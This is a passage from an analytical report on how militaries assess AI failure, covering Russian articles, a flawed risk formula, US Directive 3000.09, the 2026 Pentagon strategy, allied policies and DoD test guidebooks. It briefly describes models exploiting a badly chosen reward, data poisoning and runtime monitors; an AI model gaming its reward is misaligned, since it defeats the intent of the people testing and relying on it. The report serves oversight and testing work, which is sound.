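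Burenok also raised that question in a talk at a Russian defence forum the same year. The published version, *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs* (Burenok, 2021), sets out eight problems, many of them legal. One is whom to punish when a machine commits a war crime. Burenok doubts that the commander should answer for it, because a commander cannot control a system with "strong" AI, meaning AI close to the human mind. Another is how to keep a system's self-improvement within acceptable limits, which Burenok calls the problem of "bad upbringing".

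Burenok also wants guaranteed protection against hackers who might plant malicious programs and distort what a system does. Some specialists believe strong AI could defend itself, but Burenok says there is no convincing evidence for this because strong AI does not exist. The talk also raises, but does not answer, the question of which signs a system would use to tell combatants from non-combatants when both are in the same place.

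The oddest item is "mental stability". Burenok suggests that a strong AI might go mad, as a person can, under jamming, electromagnetic radiation or the impact of blasts, bullets and shrapnel. An engineer would probably describe the same events as damaged hardware or corrupted input. But the worry is reasonable, because a jammed or damaged weapon could keep acting dangerously instead of stopping. The last of the eight problems is that soldiers may see little reason to improve their skills if AI does most of the work.

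Burenok's evidence of harm comes from American operations. The talk cites a Pakistani defence ministry figure of at least 67 civilians killed in 317 American drone strikes since 2008. People piloted those drones remotely and chose the targets, so the strikes are weak evidence of how AI fails. Burenok also dismisses the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as a declaration of good intentions with no means of carrying them out. The talk lists four of the five principles the Pentagon had adopted and omits reliability. Burenok cites a Russian news site for the principles, so the omission may not be deliberate.

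### A formula for AI risk in staff work

Nikolaev and Abramov (2025) tried to quantify such worries in *Methodology for Assessing Risks of Artificial Intelligence Technologies Application*, which covers AI that military headquarters might use to gather and analyse information. Both work at the Military University of Radioelectronics. Nikolaev holds a doctorate in economics, and Abramov teaches in the foreign-languages department. They present the method as a tool of "military-economic analysis" to help decide whether using AI for this work is rational, and say that nobody has yet studied the question in depth.

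The article defines risk as the possibility of an event that makes the headquarters unable to carry out its information tasks. It divides an AI system into hardware, software, information and personnel, and lists internal and external risk factors for each. For information, the internal factor is poorly chosen training data, and the external factors are enemy action and sparse or uninformative reports. Enemy action is also an external factor for the other three parts.

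Most of the threats, they say, are the same as for older analytical software, but those to the software and information differ. In a traditional system, the main danger is an error in the algorithm or an enemy's interference with it. In an AI system, it is a badly trained model, or errors and distortions in the training data and incoming data, which an enemy may also cause. *Some Approaches to the Analysis of Factors Affecting the Information Security* (Zatsarinny and Suchkov, 2023), by civilian engineers at a research centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences, also traces the main threat specific to AI to training.

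The method has five stages. Analysts map the system's parts, list the risk factors, choose indicators, test the system under realistic conditions, and calculate the result. During the tests they count how often each threat causes a failure. The result is the probability that the system works without failing, so a value closer to 1 means less risk.

The example below applies the formulas, with invented inputs, to an imaginary system that sorts intelligence reports. Testers run 200 trials and examine the information part in detail. The other three parts each score 0.98.

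| Indicator | How Nikolaev and Abramov calculate it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a threat | Failures the threat caused ÷ number of trials | Forged reports: 20 ÷ 200 = 0.10; altered images: 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05; missing reports: 20 ÷ 200 = 0.10; skewed training data: 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05 |
| Risk factor | Product of the probabilities of its threats | Enemy action: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005; thin flow of reports: 0.10; training data: 0.05 |
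| External risk | Product of the external factors | 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005 |
| Internal risk | Product of the internal factors | 0.05 |
| Reliability of one part | (1 − internal risk) × (1 − external risk) | 0.95 × 0.9995 = 0.950 |
| Reliability of the system, if every part must work | Product of the four parts | 0.950 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.894 |

The calculation contains a mistake that makes the system look too reliable. Nikolaev and Abramov assume that any one threat is enough to make the system fail, but they multiply the probabilities of the threats, which gives the much smaller chance that all of them occur together. The chance that none occurs is the product of the chances of avoiding each one: 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.731. The published formula implies that the information part would fail in about 10 trials out of 200. With the correction, it would fail in about 54, and the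 reliability of the whole system drops from 0.894 to 0.688.

The score also rises when testers find more faults. Suppose they discover another flaw in the training data that causes 10 more failures in the 200 trials. The internal risk becomes 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the score for the information part rises from 0.950 to 0.997, although it should fall to 0.694. Testers could also raise the score by listing one threat as two. Nikolaev and Abramov call for a standard list of typical threats, which would prevent such splitting but would not fix the formula's error.

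The article gives another formula for parts that back one another up, where the system fails only if every part does. Both formulas assume that failures are independent, even though the article argues at length that the risks are "codependent". When every part must work, this assumption is usually cautious, because one attack that disables two parts causes only one system failure. The assumption is much less safe for backups. For two copies of a model that each work 95% of the time, the formula gives a reliability of 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9975. But if both were trained on the same flawed data, they will misread the same reports, and the true figure will stay close to 0.95.

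The method would still have gaps if its arithmetic were corrected. It counts a late summary and a false one as one failure each, although the false one could lead to far more deaths. Testers can count only the failures they notice, so they may record a hallucination as a success. The measured probability of forged reports depends on how often the testers chose to forge them, which is a poor guide to how often a real enemy would.

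The article contains no results from a real system and does not indicate that any headquarters has used the method. It is therefore better evidence of what worries two military lecturers than of how Russian headquarters assess AI.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper in a Russian journal on the economics of armaments, Buravlev and Vetoshkin argue that AI cannot replace a human being because it has no soul or moral sense, and that it belongs in work that is dangerous or wasteful for people. They consider trust especially important for military AI and propose measuring it with the mathematical models that teachers use to grade exams. An exam works because a student who answers a sample of questions well probably understands the rest of the subject. This inference is weaker for a neural network, as *PLA Daily*'s warning about models with high scores and low ability suggests.

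### Civilian engineers on autonomous weapons

Civilian engineers at Penza State Technological University study autonomous machines whose failure could kill people. In *Genesis of Risks of Artificial Intelligence and Their Implementation in Autonomous Systems*, Prokofiev (2025) uses weapons as the example because they could do the most damage. He describes seven ways autonomy could lead to disaster, some of which, such as terrorists buying cheap drones, require no malfunction.

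Prokofiev calls automation bias perhaps one of the most insidious of the "boring" risks, and argues that a more accurate machine may make it worse, because users trust it more and are less likely to notice when it fails. An early-warning system that has been right a thousand times might therefore be more dangerous the next time than one that has often raised false alarms.

Complexity can also lead to escalation. A drone swarm might wrongly classify small movements by an enemy swarm as possibly hostile and take a slightly more defensive posture. The enemy's software then classifies that change as hostile and responds in kind, which seems to confirm the first swarm's assessment. This emergent behaviour can occur even if neither swarm is faulty. Prokofiev adds that much the same could happen between governments that rely on AI for advice.

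Speed is another danger, because machines may leave people too little time to think. Prokofiev also gives the opposing argument that if AI detects an attack sooner and shortens the time needed to respond, leaders may have more time to use their judgement. The outcome would depend on whether leaders used the extra time or felt pressed to act at once.

Prokofiev's main remedy is verification, which means proving that a system has certain formal properties. Verification can show that a system meets its specification, but if the specification left out the enemy's decoys, a verified system could still attack them. Prokofiev also recommends wargames and simulations to study how speed and automation affect decisions. Prokofiev considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons impractical, partly because inspectors could not easily tell an autonomous drone from a remotely piloted one.

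Much of this comes from foreign sources. Prokofiev relies on publications by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a RAND report and a report by the charity Founders Pledge. The opinion figures also come from RAND. In one chart, 31% of respondents agree that autonomous weapons make mistakes more often than people do, and 40% disagree. In another, 57% want a ban on the grounds that nobody can hold such a weapon accountable. Some respondents seem to oppose autonomous weapons without believing that they are error-prone.

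These figures cannot come from a survey of 29 specialists, the number Prokofiev gives for the RAND study. With 29 respondents, each person would count for about 3.4%, but one of the charts shows 0.76% giving no answer. A companion article in the same issue, which Prokofiev co-wrote, cites the same RAND report and gives 2,500 respondents, which fits much better.

Mikheev, Prokofiev and Semochkina (2025) begin that companion article, *The Artificial Intelligence Risks When Used in Sociotechnical Systems*, with accidents involving Uber's self-driving cars, which they attribute to five kinds of cause. The technology had trouble recognising objects and predicting where pedestrians would go, and rules in the software delayed the car's reaction to hazards. The organisation supervised safety poorly. Its culture favoured performance figures and ignored operating staff. Engineers did not know enough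 about how the car might fail, and were slow to examine unexpected incidents. Finally, the structure of the operation let a small failure in one place spread to others.

This is a broader account of failure than Nikolaev and Abramov's, in which people matter mainly because they make mistakes or lack skills. A count of failed trials would not show the influence of managers who press for quick results, even though they may decide which trials take place.

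Mikheev and colleagues then borrow from RAND a life cycle for autonomous weapons, in which people exercise control from the legal rules that precede design to the analysis of damage after combat. They draw five requirements from it:

- engineers should set standards of reliability and predictability, and keep checking them after the system enters service;
- an operator should be able to redirect or stop the system in time;
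- an operator should be able to learn why it acted as it did;
- designers should limit the kinds of task it performs;
- operators should limit the area in which it moves, and it can be programmed to abandon the task and return if it strays.

These measures suit a car on a public road better than a drone under attack. An operator cannot stop a drone if jamming has cut the radio link. If an enemy jams or falsifies its satellite navigation, the drone may not detect that it has left its permitted area and may be unable to find its way back. The article does not discuss either case.

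*Artificial Intelligence in the Issues of Reliability and Quality of Robotics*, by Godunov, Shishkov and colleagues, also has authors in Penza, including two at the local branch of a military logistics academy. Its abstract opens in nearly the same words as that of Mikheev and colleagues, with "complex military systems" in place of "socio-technical systems". Mikheev and colleagues, who are civilians, set out to identify sources of risk, whereas Godunov and colleagues set out to identify the advantages of AI and conclude that it makes military operations more accurate, faster and safer. Because the wording is so similar, the two abstracts can hardly count as independent observations, whichever came first.

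### Whether the war in Ukraine changed the subject

The 2025 articles by Nikolaev and Abramov, by Prokofiev, and by Mikheev and colleagues do not mention the war Russia has fought in Ukraine since February 2022. Drones and jamming are widespread in that war, and it would be surprising if Russian engineers had learned nothing about how AI fails in such conditions. Slow publication doesn't explain the omission, since Nikolaev and Abramov cite a web page they consulted in September 2024, two and a half years after the invasion.

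The earliest of these texts is one of the most explicit about jamming. Burenok named electronic warfare as a threat to AI in 2021, before the invasion. A year later, Lieutenant General Sergeantov and two co-authors discussed similar weaknesses in *Voennaya Mysl* as an opportunity to defeat an opponent. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), a bulletin from the American research organisation CNA, translated their article. They observe that a technologically leading state builds complex systems to command its troops and weapons, and that more complex systems have more vulnerable elements to destroy or suppress. The same reasoning would apply to any complex system that Russia built.

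Target recognition receives less attention. Burenok treated distinguishing combatants from civilians as an unsolved problem. Four years later, Prokofiev listed it among the expected benefits of autonomous weapons, summarising expert opinion that future systems may do it better than people. Prokofiev cited no evidence from Ukraine, where smoke, camouflage and decoys would severely test the claim.

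Operator control is a more common theme, but the articles rarely connect it with jamming. *Militarization of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gnatik, 2024), by a philosopher at a civilian university in Moscow, argues that AI weapons leave the operator less time to understand the situation, and that the output of opaque models is hard to check. Gnatik regards the removal of people from decisions as the main threat. Jamming would add to this threat, because a drone that loses contact with its operator must either give up the attack or choose the target itself. An army that wants its drones to keep working under jamming therefore has a reason to accept the loss of control that Gnatik fears.

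These articles do not show that the war has changed Russian views of AI failure, but they are poor evidence that it has not. Prokofiev gives the secrecy of many projects as one reason for relying on expert opinion. Burenok's *On the Prospects for the Development of Armaments* (2024) considers how combat in the war has changed the demands on artillery, armour and drones. Despite having headed a defence ministry institute, Burenok worked from open sources, or at least published only what they could support. Russian law has also punished "discrediting" the armed forces since March 2022, so an engineer who describes a failure at the front may risk prosecution as well as their career. A general formula such as Nikolaev and Abramov's is much safer to publish because it exposes no weakness in a particular weapon.

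The record is thin for reasons besides secrecy. In 2021, Fink already found serious Russian analysis of military AI scarce amid excited media coverage of particular weapons. The few accessible texts also overlap. Prokofiev contributed to both 2025 Penza articles and to a 2023 article on the reliability of critical AI systems, so the three partly repeat one person's reading. Reviewers and translators also filter the record by choosing the *Voennaya Mysl* articles they expect to interest Western readers. In *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) compare Russian and Chinese writing, but any such comparison must allow for how much of the Russian engineers' concern began as summaries of SIPRI and RAND work.

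## Military directives and policies on AI

Journal articles show what their authors worry about, while directives show which failures an institution puts resources into preventing, presumably because it considers them likely or serious enough to justify the effort. Among the countries considered here, the United States has published the most detailed rules, but its two main documents prioritise different risks. A directive on autonomous weapons requires developers to reduce the chance that a weapon attacks the wrong target, whereas a strategy from January 2026 treats slow adoption as the greater danger.

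### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It focuses mainly on the "unintended engagement", in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, or causes unacceptable collateral damage.

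The directive defines failure to include both actual and perceived loss of function. The causes it lists include human error, coding errors, lost communications, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so developers must guard against both accidents and enemy action. Bad training data is not on the list, although scarce data is a leading complaint among Chinese engineers. The list is only illustrative, and much of it is old. The 2023 text repeats word for word the last part of the 2012 list, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

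The same definition requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so a weapon that avoided mistakes by never firing would not comply.

Unless a weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before fielding, they must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that trained operators can readily understand it and switch it off. Four groups of weapons are exempt from this review:

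- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that strike equipment to defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against urgent or mass attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that strike equipment to defend deployed vehicles or vessels with nobody aboard;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The second exemption covers weapons such as a ship's gun that has only seconds to stop a missile. The department presumably considers failing to stop the attack a greater risk than firing by mistake. The gun could still kill people if it fired on an occupied aircraft misidentified as a missile.

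The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters more for automation bias. If software picks out a vehicle and an operator selects it for attack after a quick glance, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous, and the directive does not require a senior official to review it. The weapon must still pass realistic tests, and its display must be clear to trained operators. The directive does not cover planning software that is not part of a weapon, including a language model that recommends a bad strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, considers treating the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

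Any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver clause does not mention the section that requires testing, so on paper an urgent weapon could skip the review but not the tests. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence bill, that the department must now notify Congress within 30 days of granting a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and say how long it should last. They suggest that Congress also require an update when a waiver runs longer than planned, since a temporary exception could otherwise continue for years with little scrutiny.

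The directive may soon change, or may already have changed. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) dated the latest update to January 2023. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the new version as still pending. The department does not appear to have published one by early December, though it could have issued one without making it public.

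Congress may also intervene. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House draft of the next defence bill would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the person responsible for each use of force. The Senate draft would write a much more detailed policy into law. It keeps the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not directly address the waiver.

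### Speed as a priority in 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued its AI strategy as a memorandum from the secretary. The memorandum tells staff that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It does not define alignment. AI researchers usually use the word to mean how closely a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, but here it may refer to imperfect systems in general. On either reading, the department is willing to tolerate some misbehaviour to avoid falling behind. The memorandum does not estimate either risk or explain how the department compared them.

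Based on that judgement, the memorandum requires the department's digital and AI office to get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion. The office must also measure how fast the strategy's leading projects deploy their software. The memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which staff must remove obstacles to rapid fielding. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute.

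Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so on a plain reading of its authority the board could waive parts of the directive, perhaps including the testing rules that the directive's own waiver does not cover. It is unclear whether the department reads the board's authority that way. The board could not waive the duty to notify Congress, because that duty is set by law.

The strategy does identify ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers as a fault in AI models, and orders benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. It also objects to suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and orders contract language permitting "any lawful use". The unclassified text does not mention hallucination, automation bias or data poisoning.

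Updating AI quickly can arguably make it more reliable. The strategy calls for gathering feedback from operators within days and releasing updates quickly, which might let a force correct a fault before it causes much harm. Directive 3000.09 partly reflects this reasoning, since it requires officials to verify before fielding that engineers can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. But a new model can also introduce new faults, and test results from the old one may no longer apply. The directive therefore requires further testing after changes, whereas the strategy measures how quickly the changes arrive.

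The presidential memorandum of June 2026 also calls for faster adoption, but it puts more emphasis on reliability. It requires agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. One risk it emphasises is that a company or an enemy could disable, degrade or alter a system soldiers depend on. Agencies must guard against this through contracts or other means, and must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law permits. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House.

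Congress has set a slower timetable for assessing models. Basumallik and colleagues report that the department has until June 2027 to finish a standard framework for assessing its AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A commercial model could therefore reach users within a month of its release and be obsolete before the department had to assess it. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, which could exclude a targeting tool that a small specialist staff relies on.

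The same law requires a security framework that addresses data poisoning and tampering. When applying the framework to contractors, the department must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks, a trade-off that the January strategy settles in one sentence.

### Britain, NATO, India and Japan

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It implements five ethical principles, including reliability, that the ministry adopted in 2022. JSP 936 covers AI throughout defence, including planning and office software that the American Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Defence organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess the ethical risks of what they build. Riskier projects need more senior approval, whereas under the American directive,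 who must approve a weapon depends mainly on how it selects targets and what it attacks.

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 and kept the six principles of responsible use agreed in 2021. They cover lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, bias and "governability", which includes the ability to switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways. The alliance does not approve or forbid its members' weapons, so the strategy needs no provision for waiving approval. It leaves much of the certification to national procedures.

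India's armed forces launched a framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in October 2024. Its principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It gives developers and evaluators criteria for judging a system. The defence ministry's announcement does not describe anything like the American senior review.

Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 on the responsible use of AI in the research and development of defence equipment. The guidelines classify equipment as high-risk according to how much the AI affects the use of destructive force. High-risk projects go through a legal and policy review as well as a technical one. Because the guidelines cover research and development, they are less useful to a unit that finds a fault after the equipment enters service.

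The allied documents are similar partly because the allies borrowed from one another. The Pentagon's 2020 principles, which Directive 3000.09 reprints, call for AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. NATO's 2021 reliability principle is almost the same. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that each military reached the same concern independently.

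### Published policy in China and Russia

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology noted in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on intelligentised warfare, its term for warfare in which AI is central to sensing, command and weapons. This probably still holds for public documents, though the PLA may well have internal rules. The 2026 reviews by Lim and by Wang and colleagues rely on newspapers and journals, which suggests that they had little published doctrine to use.

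China has been more forthcoming in diplomacy. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons, calling on states to keep weapons under human control. The foreign ministry, which represents China at such meetings, does not command the PLA. The paper sets out a position that China was willing to take in public, but does not specify who in the PLA must approve an autonomous weapon, or on what evidence.

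In 2022, Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI. Russia has told delegates at UN talks on autonomous weapons about the concept, but does not appear to have published the full text. Russian diplomats at those talks have described several means of control, such as limits on a weapon's targets, area and time of operation, and an operator's ability to intervene. A year before the concept's adoption, Burenok complained that the Pentagon's principles came with no means of carrying them out, and outsiders cannot tell whether the Russian concept has any.

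Practice in Russia may also have developed separately from the concept. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a move towards software for particular battlefield tasks, such as Glaz, a program that extracts coordinates from drone video. Such a tool might give a false position when no autonomous weapon is involved, and a policy written only for autonomous weapons would not cover that error.

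### Duties outside tested conditions

Directive 3000.09 would place duties on several people in the following hypothetical case. An American autonomous drone finds and destroys radar vehicles. Engineers test it in a desert, senior officials approve it for desert use, and a year later a commander wants to use it in snow.

The commander must use the drone in ways consistent with its testing and approval. The service that owns it must provide for monitoring to detect when a change in its surroundings calls for more tests. If the new environment is so different that the original approval doesn't cover it, the drone needs a new senior review before development and another before fielding. The same applies to substantial changes in its algorithms, mission, targets or expected enemy countermeasures.

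Designers must also ensure that the drone breaks off an attack or obtains more input from an operator if it cannot complete the attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. This works only if the drone can detect that it has exceeded a limit. It might detect from its position that it has left its permitted area, but if it misclassifies a snow-covered lorry as a radar vehicle with high confidence, it may detect no error and attack.

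Much also depends on the word "substantially", which the directive does not define. The service that owns the drone must decide whether to submit it for a new review, and may be in a hurry to use it. The service can ask a working group of officials for advice, but the directive does not require it to.

The other documents attach different duties to the same failure.

| Document | Duty concerning conditions outside those tested | Who must act |
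|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Keep use consistent with testing; monitor for changes; seek a new review if conditions differ substantially; break off or consult an operator if limits cannot be met | Commanders, the owning service, senior officials and designers |
| US AI strategy (January 2026) | None in the unclassified text | Nobody named |
| US presidential memorandum (June 2026) | Assure that AI is robust, including outside intended operating conditions | National security agencies |
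| Britain's JSP 936, through its reliability principle | Review and test performance limits regularly, particularly when a system enters a new context | Those responsible for the system |
| NATO strategy | Test within defined uses; be able to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves | NATO and its members |
| India's framework | Evaluate robustness; the public announcement gives no separate duty for untested conditions | Developers and evaluators |
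| Japan's guidelines | Review reliability and safety during research and development | Project teams and ministry reviewers |
| China's position paper | Keep weapons under human control | States |
| Russia's statements at UN talks | Limit targets, area and time; allow an operator to intervene | States and operators |

The American directive is mostly meant to keep a weapon within the conditions for which officials approved it. Britain's principle allows for forces moving systems into new settings and requires them to check performance again. The presidential memorandum is more ambitious, because it defines robustness as maintaining "a level of performance" even outside intended conditions, but it does not specify the level. Proving that a system meets this standard would also be hard, since testers cannot try every condition that the designers failed to foresee. Chinese authors in Bresnick's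 sample made the same complaint about autonomous weapons in general.

All these authorities recognise that a system may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions, but they could give the commander different answers about flying the drone in the snow. Under the directive, an official might forbid the flight until a new review is complete, while under the British principle more testing might be enough. NATO's principles would require a means of switching the drone off, which helps only if someone notices the mistake in time and the radio link still works.

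### Compliance and foreign readers

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials told the auditors that projects with AI capabilities did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines.

Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) gives figures from the same audit. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. About 55% were complete, against a target of 76% for the end of the previous fiscal year. The division that supports the work had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The auditors also found that the department counted finished tasks but did not measure whether responsible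 AI was being put into practice.

These delays affect Directive 3000.09, which relies on the 2022 plan for its definition of "robust AI" and requires officials reviewing a weapon with AI to verify that its use will be consistent with that plan. The reviewers may therefore be checking weapons against standards that other offices have not finished implementing. An earlier audit by the DoD Inspector General also found that two foundational documents on the AI office's role were still drafts in June 2024, which left other parts of the department unsure of the office's responsibilities.

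The audits concern the department's AI policies in general and do not show that any autonomous weapon went into service without the required review. They are possible only because Congress has auditors who publish their findings. Nobody outside the PLA or the Russian defence ministry can check their internal rules in the same way, so the longer record of American lapses does not mean that American forces comply less than Chinese or Russian forces.

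Governments may also publish a rule to reassure allies or embarrass rivals. The Pentagon announced the 2023 directive on the day it took effect, and its news service covered it in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The directive has the department's head of public affairs approve guidance on how to discuss autonomous weapons in public. The following month, the United States issued a declaration on military AI for other states to join. Grantland and colleagues quote the declaration's call for data sources and design procedures that defence personnel can audit, and the directive's ethical principles use much the same wording.

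Most of the directive, however, consists of instructions that would be of little use to diplomats or as publicity. It specifies which under secretary approves a weapon at which stage, and when a software change requires testers to examine the whole system again. A programme manager who ignores these instructions may be unable to field the weapon. They are better evidence of what the department wanted to prevent than the principles it shares with its allies. The published Chinese position and the Russian statements, both addressed to foreign diplomats, contain little comparable detail.

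## Guides for testing and certifying military AI

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons, but test engineers have to work out how to run them. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook offers methods for developmental testing of AI systems, meaning tests run while engineers are still designing and building them. The guidebook is advisory. The Department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the office that wrote the guidebook, describes formally approved policy as "not yet available".

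The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September as a companion. In June 2025, Jordan and Sparrow had invited engineers to help with a second version of the AI guidebook. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, has entries up to April 2026 but does not list a second version.

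### Requirements and training data

The guidebook groups its questions for testers into four steps: the data, the trained model, the complete system and the system in service. Testers should also help with the requirements beforehand, because a bad requirement can spoil everything that follows. The Department of Defense warns against comparisons such as "detects targets as well as humans". That wording does not specify whether the human is the best available or an average one, or whether the machine must match people in typical conditions or in the worst ones.

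A requirement that is easy to test can still do harm. In one of the guidebook's examples, developers of a chemical-weapon detector aim for a high probability of detecting an attack. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. If the detector sampled the air every ten minutes and gave a false alarm for 1% of clean samples, its crew would put on masks needlessly about ten times a week.

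Testers next verify that the data is correct, properly labelled and free of poisoning. They then validate it by checking that it suits the mission, and an authorised official accredits it for a particular use. For an imaginary drone that attacks radar vehicles, verification would catch a lorry labelled as a radar, and validation would catch a lack of pictures taken in snow. The Department of Defense also expects problems when one object appears too often in the data. Engineers call this "giraffing", because a model trained on too many pictures of giraffes may detect them in pictures that contain none.

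Another risk of synthetic data is that a model may learn a pattern that exists only in the simulation. Developers seldom know in advance which patterns a model will rely on. The guidebook suggests comparing the statistical structure of the real and synthetic data, and monitoring during training for a gap in the model's performance on the two.

Developers usually hold back 10% to 30% of the data for testing, and the guidebook recommends reserving some of that for independent testers. Test data is hard to choose. Good results on data that closely resembles the training data are little evidence of how the model will perform in unfamiliar conditions, but if the data differs too much, the model may fail without the testers learning anything useful. The Department of Defense describes measures of similarity as a research topic and expects experts to use their judgement where such measures are lacking.

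Testers may not be able to see the training data, because a contractor may regard it as valuable intellectual property and standard contract terms may cover neither the data nor the model. The guidebook therefore recommends that test engineers advise on contracts early. Testers without access have to treat the model as a black box and look for its faults from outside.

### From the model to the battlefield

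The next step is to test the trained model, where a high score can hide poor performance. Suppose the drone's software examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 carry radars. It finds 99% of the radar vehicles, a measure called recall, and wrongly reports 1% of the others. Its accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right, is also 99%, but a program that never reported a radar vehicle would score 99.9%. The software makes about 100 false reports and 10 correct ones, so its precision, the share of its reports that are right, is only about 9%.

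The Department of Defense also expects models to be brittle, meaning a tiny change in the input can completely change the output. Engineers can test an aircraft at selected speeds and altitudes and estimate its performance in between, because performance usually changes smoothly and physics predicts the exceptions, such as those near the speed of sound. No comparable theory predicts where a machine-learning model will suddenly fail, so testers who interpolate between a few points tend to overestimate how predictable the model is. The guidebook tells testers to measure worst-case performance separately from the average, using automated searches that use each result to choose the next test.

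A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. The drone might recognise radar vehicles by their tracks in the sand, which would work on a desert range but fail on a road. Some explainability methods can expose this by removing or altering parts of the input to see which ones affect the answer. Models that learn by trial and error may instead exploit a badly chosen reward. The guidebook compares this to an office that rewards staff for the number of forms they process and gets careless work.

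Engineers then put the model into the complete system, first in simulation and later in prototypes. Failures at this stage are likely to come from emergent behaviour between parts that each passed their own tests. One common precaution is runtime assurance, a monitor that switches to a simpler and more dependable program when the model appears unreliable. The Department of Defense points out that this adds work for testers, who must show that the monitor detects problems, that the switch happens in time, and that the simpler program can do the job.

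People can also fail, because they trust the machine too much or too little or have too much to watch. The guidebook recommends testing with representative soldiers rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, whose unusual skill makes a system look good. Testers should also check whether operators can still stop the system when they are tired, overloaded or bored. The department has established measures of workload, but it says its measures of how well people and machines work as a team are incomplete.

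After fielding, the main danger is drift, a decline in performance as conditions change. An enemy may adopt new tactics, or a camera lens may get dirty. Testers can detect some drift by comparing recent inputs with the training data, and they should agree in advance how far performance may fall before somebody intervenes. If engineers retrain the model, they must repeat parts of the sequence. The Department of Defense therefore advises programmes to keep test teams and equipment that they would normally give up once a system entered service.

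In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) presented the same approach for the Pentagon's developmental test office. They described testing as a process that begins at the start of the system's life cycle, rather than as a single event. This makes sense for AI, but it gives a commander no obvious point when testing is finished.

### The number of trials behind a reliability claim

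A standard calculation shows how many trials it takes to support a reliability claim. If a system works with probability R each time, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. To demonstrate reliability R at confidence C, testers need enough trials to make that chance no greater than 1 − C:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, and therefore n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

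To demonstrate 99% reliability at 95% confidence, testers need 299 trials with no failures, because ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1. For 99.9% reliability at the same confidence, they need 2,995, and each additional nine multiplies the number by about ten. One failure raises the requirement for 99% reliability from 299 trials to 473.

The 95% means that a system with a reliability of 99% or less would pass all 299 trials at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the system is reliable. This guarantee is useful for a missile fuse, which does one task in conditions that engineers can reproduce. For AI, the guarantee depends on several assumptions that often fail.

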